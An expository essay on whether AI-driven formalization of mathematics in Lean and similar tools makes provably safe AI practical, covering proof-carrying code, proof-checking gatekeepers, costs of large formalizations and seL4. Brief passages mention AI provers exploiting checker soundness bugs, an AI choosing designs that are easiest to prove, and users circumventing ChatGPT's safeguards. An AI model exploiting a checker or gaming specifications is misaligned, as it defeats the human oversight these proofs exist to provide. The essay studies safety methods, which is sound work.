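# What autonomous formalization of mathematics implies for provably safe AI

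## The argument from cheap proofs to safe AI

Formal verification is the practice of proving that a program or device meets its specification, a formal statement of what it must do or must never do, for every input the specification covers. Chip designers and a few software projects have relied on it for decades. Provably safe AI is the proposal to apply formal verification to AI, so that a powerful system would run, or act, only with a mathematical proof that it stays within stated limits. One obstacle was that such proofs took experts years to write. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to turn hard mathematics into machine-checked proofs with little human help, which is called autonomous formalization. The question is how much closer this brings provably safe AI.

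### A proof that a machine can check

Ordinary mathematical proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert about a century ago: a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, ending with the theorem, in which every Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the implication Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. Checking such a list takes no insight, because a program can look for each entry among the axioms or find the two earlier entries that yield it.

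Almost nobody writes proofs in that raw form. People use a proof assistant, which is software with its own language for stating theorems and proving them; Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the best known. This is a complete theorem in Lean, to the effect that two even numbers add up to an even number:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
  (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

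The part before `:=` gives the theorem's name and its statement, that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) for any natural numbers a and b. The second line is the proof. It uses `Nat.mul_add`, the distributive law, which is already proved in Lean's library. Applied to 2, a and b, the law gives 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b, and `.symm` reverses the equation. If we changed the statement to the false 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) + 1 but kept the second line, Lean would report an error. If Lean is sound, it would reject any other second line too.

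Lean does this by treating the statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in a programming language, and the proof as an object of that type. Checking the proof is then the same kind of task as checking that nobody passes text to a function that expects a number. Logicians call this link the Curry–Howard correspondence. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) explains that Leonardo de Moura originally built Lean at Microsoft Research to certify bug-free code, and that the correspondence lets the same tool certify mathematics.

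The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, alone decides whether a proof is accepted. Other parts are larger and more fallible, such as the tactics, which are automated procedures that fill in routine steps. A buggy tactic wastes its user's time, but the kernel still checks whatever it produces. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) illustrate this in *Provably safe systems* by counting candidate proofs. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2⁴⁰ strings of length 40, about a trillion. The checker for Metamath, one of the simpler proof systems, is some 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.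 The search becomes much smaller if a well-chosen intermediate statement splits the 40-symbol proof into two halves of 20, because there are then only 2 × 2²⁰ strings to try, about two million.

A quick and reliable checker makes an unreliable prover tolerable. Kontorovich, a number theorist, considers a language model that gets 99% of its steps right. The chance that it completes 1,000 independent steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. He would not rely on an AI that wrote a hundred papers a day with only one of them wrong, because he would have to read all hundred to find it. He would gladly use an AI that wrote ten papers a year with checked proofs, provided he had learned to read the formal statements and could confirm that they meant what he intended. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies the same reasoning to code, arguing that it doesn't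 matter if a model hallucinates nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

### The same machinery on a program

Suppose that an infusion pump delivers a drug to a patient and that an AI system chooses the rate. A three-line Lean function can keep the rate under a limit, and a theorem about the function can state that it does:

```lean
def cap (limit rate : Nat) : Nat :=
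  if rate ≤ limit then rate
  else limit

theorem cap_safe (limit rate : Nat) : cap limit rate ≤ limit := by
  unfold cap; split <;> omega
```

The specification is the inequality `cap limit rate ≤ limit`. The proof expands the definition (`unfold`), separates its two branches (`split`) and proves each with `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic. The first branch applies only when `rate` does not exceed the limit, and its result is `rate`. In the second, the result is the limit itself. `omega` finds the argument for each branch, and the kernel checks it. The theorem covers all of the infinitely many pairs of numbers, whereas testing a million pairs would check only those.

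Larger verified programs follow the same pattern. Kleppmann mentions an operating-system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols. For narrow questions, nobody has to write a proof. SMT solvers automatically settle questions in a simple logical language, and they run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's S3 storage service, according to *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* by Galois, a company that works on formal methods. Proof assistants can express nearly anything, but that generality has made them hard to use. Galois quotes a researcher who wrote in 2006 that he had "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated" as in his first weeks with one.

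### Three different goals

People who link proofs to AI safety may have any of three goals in mind, and the example of the pump shows how they differ.

One is verified software. The theorem is about the pump's firmware, and AI's only role, if it has one, is to write the code and the proof. Kleppmann expects such verification to become mainstream. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) discusses a whole verified software stack with de Moura. Companies have also formed around the idea. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz reports on the startup &Truth, which wants to verify in hours or days what takes experts years. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes Axiom's plan for a verified foundation on which AI agents could write software.

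Another is verified software around an AI system. The function `cap` could sit between the AI and the pump. The theorem concerns only what reaches the pump, so it would hold however opaque or erratic the AI was, but it would prove nothing about the AI itself. A more ambitious version is a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system's output through only when it comes with an accepted proof of safety.

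The most demanding guarantee is about the AI system's own behaviour, for instance that the rates it chooses do not harm the patient. A rate below the limit can still be wrong for this patient on this day. Proving that the AI never chooses such a rate requires a mathematical description of the patient as well as the machine, and a way to reason about what the AI will choose.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. The firmware can be flawless and the cap can hold every time while the AI keeps picking bad doses.

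### The proposal in its full form

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the organisation Beneficial AI Research, made the full argument from cheap proofs to safe AI in 2023. In their scheme, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then write them out as proof-carrying code. Such code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. Under a global standard, hardware and operating systems would run nothing else. "Provable contracts" would extend the rule to physical actions, with secure hardware that checks compliance before a device does anything. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants to make and release a virus. The design software would not output a design without a proof that it was safe for humans, the DNA synthesiser would not operate without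 one, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not fly.

Humans remain responsible for the specifications, with AI assistance. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker."

Tegmark and Omohundro say the controversial part of their proposal concerns neural networks. Networks would do the learning, but the powerful systems people deployed would generally not be networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Either a language model would write the learned skill as ordinary code, or other AI systems would extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a trained network carries out. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of performance. They argue that the advantage of networks lies in how they learn, and that ordinary code can execute a known algorithm just as fast.

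They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, some course of events must violate it, and a capable enough adversary may well find that course. This is right for a finite machine with a complete formal description, since one could in principle step through every state. But the argument doesn't limit how long the proof would be, and it applies to the world outside the machine only as far as someone has described that world formally.

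A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) grouped this and similar proposals into a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The framework is more permissive than the 2023 scheme, since a guarantee may also be an upper bound on the probability of harm. The case against relying on tests alone is much the same. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

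Tegmark and Omohundro conceded in 2023 that fully automated code verification did not yet exist at the strength their plan required. In 2025, developers claimed gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad for several AI systems, about half of which used formal methods. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The same year, volunteers certified a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That proof is 17 million lines long, far too many for any person to read, so people now accept a powerful prover's work solely because it passes a check. The 2023 plan relies on the same arrangement.

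### Seven premises

Set out in full, the argument that these results make provably safe AI practical needs seven things to be true:

1. AI systems now produce formal proofs of hard statements cheaply.
2. The cost of proof is what has kept formal verification rare.
3. The ability carries over from theorems to programs.
4. The formal statement expresses what people actually want.
5. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, even from a prover that tries to cheat.
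6. The formal model matches the system that runs.
7. The properties that people can state and prove are the ones that would make an AI system safe.

Premises 1 to 3 are about cost. Kleppmann gives the economic reasoning behind the second, which is that for most systems the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them. The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, had 8,700 lines of code and took 20 person-years to prove correct. If proofs become cheap, they will cost less than the bugs they remove for a great deal of software. On the third premise, Metz reports both the hope that an AI that can prove a theorem can also prove an application free of bugs, and the complaint that software is much messier than mathematics. If any of these three premises fails, verification stays as slow and rare as it was, and nobody is misled.

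A failure of premise 4, 5 or 6 is worse, because the proof succeeds and people rely on it. The pump shows how premise 4 can fail. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy `cap_safe`, but the patient would get no drug. The specification should also require that a rate within the limit pass through unchanged, and someone has to notice that this requirement is missing.

On premise 5, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes two opposite reactions to AI-written Lean proofs in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Some people think the check settles the matter. Others reply that Lean has already had a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false, and that AI systems are likely to exploit such bugs. Tegmark and Omohundro need something close to the first view, because they rely on the checker to withstand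 an adversary smarter than its designers.

Premise 6 covers everything between the theorem and the pump on the ward. The natural numbers in `cap` have no upper bound, but the pump's chip may store a rate in 16 bits. A compiler has to translate the function, and an engineer has to wire the device so that every rate passes through `cap`.

Premise 7 matters most for the third goal. Tegmark and Omohundro start with targets that are easy to write down, such as a guarantee that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, and leave requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of an AI system that never does anything that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. They cite existing theories of harm and causation but acknowledge that neither concept is easy to formalise in general.

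Someone who only wants verified firmware does not need premise 7. Someone who wants a verified shell around an AI system needs a modest version of it: that the limit the shell enforces is worth enforcing. A guarantee about what the AI itself does requires all seven premises, and a much stronger version of premise 6, because the formal model must then describe the patient as well as the pump.

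## What formal proofs cost before and after automation

Premise 1 is that AI systems now produce formal proofs of hard statements cheaply. Before automation, such proofs could take people years. Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, in 1998, and formalizing his proof then took more than a decade. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the largest formalizations by human teams rarely exceed about 500,000 lines and can take ten years or longer. Mathlib, the shared Lean library, has grown to roughly 2 million lines since 2017, with more than 600 contributors.

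### The large formalizations of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. used its AI agent Gauss to finish a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, a precise estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. The work took three weeks and came to about 25,000 lines, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (skybrian, 2025).

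Math, Inc. then turned to sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions, for which Maryna Viazovska had won a Fields Medal. People had already done much of the work on dimension 8. Since 2024 Viazovska, Sidharth Hariharan and four colleagues had been writing a large body of Lean code and a blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks the proof into small steps. Gauss first filled 30 gaps in that code, including a version of an integral that had held the team up for months, as the team recalls on the Lean community site. In early 2026 it took five days to prove everything still missing. Math, Inc. reports that the human team had expected to need another six months. If we count the roughly two years that people had already spent, Gauss shortened a project of about 30 months to about 24.

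Dimension 24 is better evidence for premise 1. A member of the company told Scientific American that Gauss received only the paper and turned it into around 120,000 lines of code. That took two weeks, though Gauss could presumably draw on the finished code for dimension 8, where the proof uses similar techniques. Math, Inc. gives no cost for either case. Its line counts partly reflect verbosity, since the code peaked at 500,000 lines before Gauss itself condensed it to about 200,000.

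Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, is the best documented of the large runs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the run lasted from 7 to 17 August. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, some 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities. But the agents drew on a good deal of existing work, following a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's proof, building on Mathlib and adapting 106 files from two earlier human projects.

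The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that records which theorems depend on which. Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false statements early. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents planned on one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major ingredient, but they finished it that evening.

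Anthropic disclosed that the model produced about six billion output tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies charge for, but it gave no dollar cost. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates the cost at $300,000, using a comparable model's list price of $50 per million output tokens. The actual cost could be higher, because the estimate leaves out the text that the agents read, which companies also charge for, and the six billion tokens seem to cover only the successful run. It could also be lower, because Anthropic pays less than its list price for its own computing.

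Kevin Buzzard has a grant of £1 million over five years to formalize the same theorem, but it also pays for work that the 11-day run didn't deliver. He has to contribute foundational number theory to Mathlib and write a document that lets people explore the modern proof. None of Anthropic's code can enter Mathlib at present. Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers have more than 600 active submissions in their queue. Anyone who wants to build on the code must compile it, which took Buzzard nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 cores.

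In November 2026 the start-up Axiom announced an even larger formalization, of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong began in 2005. Mehta reports that Axiom's agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines, or about 2,100 lines a page. Axiom had trained its own models for mathematics, and one of its Lean experts first taught the agents good style. Axiom's staff then imposed a loose hierarchy, and the agents found their own tasks within it. Mehta doesn't report how long the work took or what it cost.

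Outsiders can confirm that such proofs exist and pass the checker, as Buzzard did for Fermat. The companies are the only source for how much time and how many tokens the proofs took, and how much of the work humans did.

### The price of a result

Published costs are more common for smaller projects. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) tested their system Theo on 32 randomly chosen problems from PutnamBench, a collection of formally stated university competition problems, and Theo proved all of them. *EconCSLib* (2026) covers research papers in economics and computation. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) covers a whole graduate textbook, whose formalization took a week. The table also includes the estimate for Fermat. The prices per paper and per theorem are the total cost divided by the number of papers or theorems.

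| Work | What the money bought | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Soltani Moakhar and colleagues | one competition problem | about $5 |
| *EconCSLib* | 13 research papers, plus about 5 in progress | about $16,000, or $900 to $1,200 a paper |
| *Automatic Textbook Formalization* | one graduate textbook | about $100,000 |
| Fermat, as The Next Web estimates | 29,511 theorems | about $300,000, or $10 a theorem |

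These prices measure different things. Theo ran on a $200 software subscription, while the $16,000 is what the same usage would cost at metered prices. The $5 applies only to the competition problems, not to the seven research papers that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also formalized.

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts for 20 papers on mathematical optimization, from 11 million for a nine-page paper to 275 million for a 30-page one. Across all 20, the agents used about 20,000 tokens per line of finished Lean, most of them on reading, planning and failed attempts. These counts don't include the human work of comparing the formal statements with the papers. Four specialists did this, two per paper, and judged 21 of the 494 statements unfaithful, although every proof had passed the checker.

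*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel et al., 2026) concludes that the core of graduate-level mathematics is now economically feasible to formalize. The agents it describes turned 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean declarations (definitions and theorems) and 500,000 lines of code. The total reported in BestHub's second-hand summary, *How Meta's AI Consumed 183 Billion Tokens*, works out to about 4 million tokens per declaration. BestHub also reports that on one textbook, with a budget of 1.2 billion tokens each, Claude Opus 4.6 formalized 92% of the material and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%.

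How much a result costs depends heavily on what others have already formalized. Rammal and colleagues write that most current research can't be formalized in Lean without a prohibitive amount of groundwork, which formalizing textbooks is meant to supply. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* therefore treats its $100,000 as an investment in infrastructure that makes later work in the field cheaper. Bai and colleagues formalized part of a textbook with the M2F system before starting on their 20 papers. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system turned 479 textbook pages into 153,853 lines of formal code in about three weeks.

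Assuming earlier results can also save money, so a low price may mean that less was proved. Theo assumes the results that a paper cites and proves only the paper's own results. According to Inc. Russia, Axiom's 1.33 million lines on an extension of the Riemann hypothesis similarly rely on three published theorems as axioms. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

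Published prices also come mostly from runs that worked. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten open problems that its model solved. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

Still, premise 1 looks right for statements whose proofs are already in the literature. Even if formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem had cost ten times The Next Web's estimate, the total would be $3 million, two or three times Buzzard's grant, for a job that specialists expected to take years.

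### Twenty person-years for seL4

Premise 2 is that formal verification has stayed rare because proofs take so much work. The usual evidence is the operating-system kernel seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, estimates that the whole effort took about 25 person-years. The 200,000-line Isabelle proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the machine.

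The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each operation does, without saying how. An executable specification, which a translator generated from a prototype in the language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code is the level that runs. The team then proved in two steps that each lower level does only what the level above it allows. In 2009 it accounted for its time as follows:

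| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Haskell prototype, with design, documentation and testing | 2 |
| Translator for the executable specification | 0.25 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof about seL4 itself | 11 |

These add up to a little under 23 person-years. The abstract specification took four person-months, and the proofs and tools took 20 person-years.

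Eight of the 11 years spent on seL4 itself went into the first step, from the abstract to the executable specification, and four-fifths of those eight years went into invariants. An invariant is a fact that holds before and after every call to the kernel, for example that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The team needed more than 150 invariants, many of which depended on one another. This work resembles what Claude's agents did when they broke Fermat's Last Theorem into thousands of intermediate statements. If the skill carries over to programs, as premise 3 requires, AI could take over most of the 11 years of work.

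### How much free proofs can save

Suppose proof makes up a share f of a project's cost. If proof becomes free and nothing else changes, the project still costs 1 − f of what it did before, so cheaper proof can cut the cost by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). If proof becomes k times cheaper instead of free, the factor is 1/((1 − f) + f/k). Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. The table gives both factors, with k = 10 for the second.

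| Share of proof in the cost | Proof ten times cheaper | Proof free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 |
| seL4, as built: 0.88 | 4.8 | 8 |
| seL4, if repeated: 0.75 | 3.1 | 4 |

The last row uses the team's own forecast that a similar kernel would take 8 person-years with the tools in place, including 6 for the proof.

Formal proof could plausibly become free or nearly free. The Next Web estimates that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem cost about three cents a line, excluding boilerplate. At that rate, the 200,000 lines of proof for seL4 would cost less than $6,000. Even if proofs about C code cost a hundred times as much per line, the total would be about $570,000. The human work on the seL4 proof took twenty person-years, which would cost $4 million at, say, $200,000 a year.

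The factor of 8 could still be too low or too high. AI systems write code and draft specifications too, so the remaining 2.75 years might also shrink. But some of the work the seL4 team counted as proof was really design. The first step of the proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of them fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design. When a failed proof exposes such a flaw, somebody has to decide what the kernel should do instead. An AI that made the decision alone might choose whatever was easiest to prove. The figures also leave out the work of redoing parts of the proof after later changes to the code.

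For someone deciding whether to verify a kernel, the relevant number is the extra cost of verification, because they have to pay for the design and code in any case. For seL4, this extra cost was about 20.6 person-years, covering the abstract specification, the translator and the proof. If proofs were free, only seven person-months would remain, a 35-fold reduction. Premise 2 therefore seems right for software like seL4, where the proof made up nearly all of the extra cost.

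### When verification pays

Kleppmann argues that verification is worthwhile when the specification and proof together cost less than the bugs it would prevent are expected to cost. For most systems, the proof alone has cost more than those bugs would. He adds that developers underestimate the cost of bugs because their users bear most of it, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

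If P falls to almost nothing, the condition becomes S < B. For seL4 in 2009, verification was worthwhile only if it prevented bugs that would cost more than 20.6 person-years of work. If the proofs were free, that threshold would fall to seven person-months, and any similar kernel whose expected bugs cost an amount between the two would become worth verifying. Kleppmann expects S to be manageable, since writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He suspects the last obstacle will be cultural, because engineers will take time to realise that the method has become practical.

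AI may also raise the other side of the inequality. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and what a team saves on review counts in favour of verification, as B does. There is also some evidence that AI lowers code quality. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports that Carnegie Mellon University researchers found AI coding tools could speed up development but also degrade the code, which can slow a project later. The article also quotes Matt Kraning of Menlo Ventures, an investor in Axiom, which hopes to sell a solution. He says the biggest problem with AI-written code is that nobody knows when it contains a bug.

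B also depends on attackers. Metz describes AI systems that find and exploit software flaws very quickly. Willison notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for the work in which Claude discovered weaknesses in cryptography, and The Next Web reports that expert reviewers had missed them. A flaw that nobody would have found in 2009 cost its owner nothing, but once a search at that price can find it, B goes up even though the code hasn't changed.

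But defenders can run the same search. If AI makes bugs easy to find, a program's owner can fix them without a specification or proof, which leaves fewer for verification to prevent. So the effect of AI attackers on B is less clear than advocates of verification suggest. Their argument is stronger where a single missed flaw would be disastrous, because bugs may remain after a search stops finding them.

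A sceptic can accept everything about P and still reject premise 2 by arguing that most software was never worth specifying, whatever the price of proof. A mathematician formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem starts with a known statement, but someone building a social media service has no such statement, and The Indian Express reports experts' warning that correctness is much harder to define there. The service also keeps changing, so its owner would have to incur S repeatedly to prevent bugs that mostly annoy people.

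The seL4 figures partly support the sceptic. The team forecast that a second kernel would take 8 person-years, only twice the estimate for a conventional kernel of that size with no assurance. An industry rule of thumb for high-level security certification, $10,000 per line of code, would have put seL4 at $87 million, for far less assurance than a proof gives. On these numbers, verification was already affordable in 2009 for the buyers who cared most. Yet verified systems are still rare, as Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* acknowledges. Part of the reason may be that, by Kleppmann's estimate, only a few hundred people have the expertise, and a forecast of 8 person-years is of little use to a company that can't hire them.

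Galois points to an obstacle other than Kleppmann's S and P, which is that every verification project tends to build its own foundations. For example, there are dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of the C language and its memory, so one project can rarely use another's proofs. The 9 person-years that the seL4 team put into frameworks and tools were the same kind of work. Galois expects AI to help build shared foundations, but until they exist, each new project will have to build some of its own.

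The sceptic's point is much weaker for properties that every program should have. Metz gives the example of an application that writes too much into memory and corrupts other data, a kind of bug that attackers use to break in. We can require that a program never do this without knowing what the program is for. One specification would serve every program in the same language, so S is close to zero for each program, and automating the proofs could be enough to make verification worthwhile. The guarantee is narrow, though, because a messaging service that never corrupts its memory can still deliver a private message to the wrong person.

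## Whether skill at theorems carries over to programs

Premise 3 is that the ability to prove theorems carries over to programs. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of &Truth, told Metz that AI has proved major open conjectures and that "we can apply the same formal methods to verifying software." But Metz writes that training AI for code verification is significantly harder.

Lean's kernel checks a proof about an infusion pump the same way it would check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the method carries over. But an AI system still has to find the proof, and proofs about programs differ from proofs in mathematics in several ways, some of which make them easier.

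### How proofs about programs differ

A problem in competition mathematics often turns on one good idea. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, give an example from the 1988 Putnam competition: show that every composite number ab equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. The trick is to choose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, because

(a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = ab.

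Once GPT-4o had found that choice, Lean's automatic tactics did the rest.

Theorems about software tend to be less surprising than those in mathematics and more laborious to prove. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 of them from 23 Lean projects on compilers, type systems, cryptographic protocols and similar subjects. The UToPiA Group's website for the benchmark gives the example that renaming the variables in a type with a function f and then with a function g gives the same result as renaming them once with g ∘ f. Hardly anyone would doubt this, but the proof needs a separate case for each way the language can build a type, so a language with thirty kinds of type needs about thirty cases. Of the VeriSoftBench proofs that Gemini 3 Pro found, 71% used case analysis or induction, compared with 38% on Verina, a benchmark of small stand-alone programs. Machines don't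 tire of this kind of work as people do, so here the difference between the domains probably favours AI.

Someone proving a mathematical theorem can also rely on a shared vocabulary. Mathlib has standard definitions of prime numbers and integrals, and these concepts appear in many of the texts language models are trained on. But most terms in a verification project are specific to it. One VeriSoftBench task uses two definitions of how a small programming language runs, one that gives a command's outcome directly and one that proceeds step by step. The task is to prove that whenever the first gives an outcome, the second reaches it too. Both definitions belong to that project, so an AI system has to work out what they mean before it can start the proof.

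Xin and colleagues found that the average PutnamBench theorem depends on 3.3 definitions and lemmas from libraries and none from its own project. The average VeriSoftBench theorem depends on 11.2 from libraries and 37.9 from its own project, counting indirect dependencies. Long chains of dependencies were the best predictor of failure. Given as much of each repository as fit in its context window, Gemini 3 Pro proved 33% of the theorems whose longest chain had one to three links, but only 16% of those with seven or more.

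Mathematical objects also stay the same throughout a proof. If x is 5 at the top of a page of mathematics, it is still 5 at the bottom. A program can overwrite x, and two names can refer to the same place in memory:

```
add_twice(p, q):
    *p = *p + *q
    *p = *p + *q
```

Here `*p` means the number stored at location p. If p holds 5 and q holds 1, the function leaves 7 in p, which is the first number plus twice the second. But if p and q are the same location and it holds 5, the first line changes it to 10 and the second to 20, whereas the formula gives 15. Any proof of the formula must therefore assume that p and q are different locations. Separation logic, a logic for programs that change memory, writes this kind of assumption as P ∗ Q, which means that memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, one satisfying P and the other Q. Lean's tools for this kind of reasoning are new.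 According to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, work on Iris-Lean, a separation logic for concurrent programs, began in 2022. Velvet, a verifier for programs that update stored data, came out in October 2025.

Concurrency adds another difficulty. Suppose two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, each read a shared counter, add 1 and write the result back. If both read 0 before either writes, the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. Two threads of three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and two threads of 20 steps each in about 138 billion. A practical proof can't check every ordering one by one, so it needs some property that each thread preserves whatever the other is doing. Input from outside has a similar effect, because a proof about a program that reads from a network has to cover every sequence of bytes anyone might send.

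Programs do have one clear advantage, because many of the facts a proof needs concern plain arithmetic or list bounds, which SMT solvers can settle automatically. Dafny and Verus, two languages for writing verified programs, rely on such solvers for most of the small steps, and the programmer mainly supplies the specification and some hints. Lean has automatic tactics too, but a Lean proof usually spells out more of the argument. Automation accounted for 29% of the tactics in Gemini 3 Pro's proofs for Verina and only 10% in its proofs for VeriSoftBench, although Xin and colleagues had excluded theorems that standard automation can prove alone.

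### What finding an invariant involves

The most important hint is usually the loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of a loop. This Dafny program adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

```dafny
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  var i: nat := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
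  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The specification, in the `ensures` line, is that twice the result equals n(n + 1). Dafny can't run the loop for every possible n, so it checks that the two invariants hold at the start, when i and s are both 0, and that each pass through the loop preserves them. The second invariant survives a pass because 2s grows by 2(i + 1), and i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2). Finally, Dafny checks that the invariants imply the specification once the loop has stopped.

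Somebody has to come up with the two `invariant` lines. The specification won't work as an invariant, because it is usually false until the last pass. With n = 10, s is 1 after the first pass, so 2s is 2 instead of 110. The natural repair is to replace n with i, giving 2s = i(i + 1). This is true on every pass but still too weak. When the loop stops, we know only that i is at least 10, and if i were 12, 2s would be 156. Adding i ≤ n forces i to equal n and completes the proof. The prover needs a statement that every pass preserves and that is strong enough to imply the result, and it has to revise its guess whenever a check fails.

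Proving a loop invariant is nearly the same as proving by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, where a mathematician assumes the formula for i and derives it for i + 1. In Lean, where programmers often write a loop as a function that calls itself, the invariant becomes a lemma proved by induction. So the skill of finding useful intermediate statements seems to carry over to programs.

Searching for a proof about a program differs from searching for a proof of a theorem mainly in where the clues come from. Claude's agents could follow a published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody publishes the invariants of a payroll program. The code itself provides many clues, though. In the example, changing one letter of the specification gave half the answer. In a large system such as seL4, strengthening one invariant can also force changes to others.

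Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, found that models wrote programs easily but struggled to add invariants in Dafny and Verus and to choose tactics in Lean. Models were already improving quickly at adding invariants. DafnyBench tests whether a model can supply the hints, including invariants, that Dafny needs to verify each of 782 programs. The best model solved 68% of them in June 2024 and 89% about a year later, in the tests by Bursuc and colleagues.

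### Scores on small programs

Bursuc and colleagues, who include Max Tegmark, use "vericoding" to mean writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They assembled 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on several thousand of them, with five attempts at most tasks. The models collectively solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, and the best single model solved 68%, 31% and 18%. Solutions were typically under 100 lines of code.

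The tasks differed somewhat between the languages, but the gap persists on the Verina tasks, which appear in all three: 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues think that Lean lagged mostly because models had trained on mathematics rather than on code verification. If they are right, skill at Lean mathematics helped little with Lean programs in 2025, which counts against premise 3. However, Dafny's solver also does much of the proving itself, and the models saw what remained to be proved in Lean only five times per task, whereas a person writing a Lean proof sees it after every step.

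This also complicates an argument in *VERINA* (2025), which introduced that benchmark of 189 programs. The paper claims that verifiable code generation has the same main difficulties in Lean as in Dafny and Verus, so results in one should inform work in the others. The difficulties may well be the same, but the success rates in 2025 were very different.

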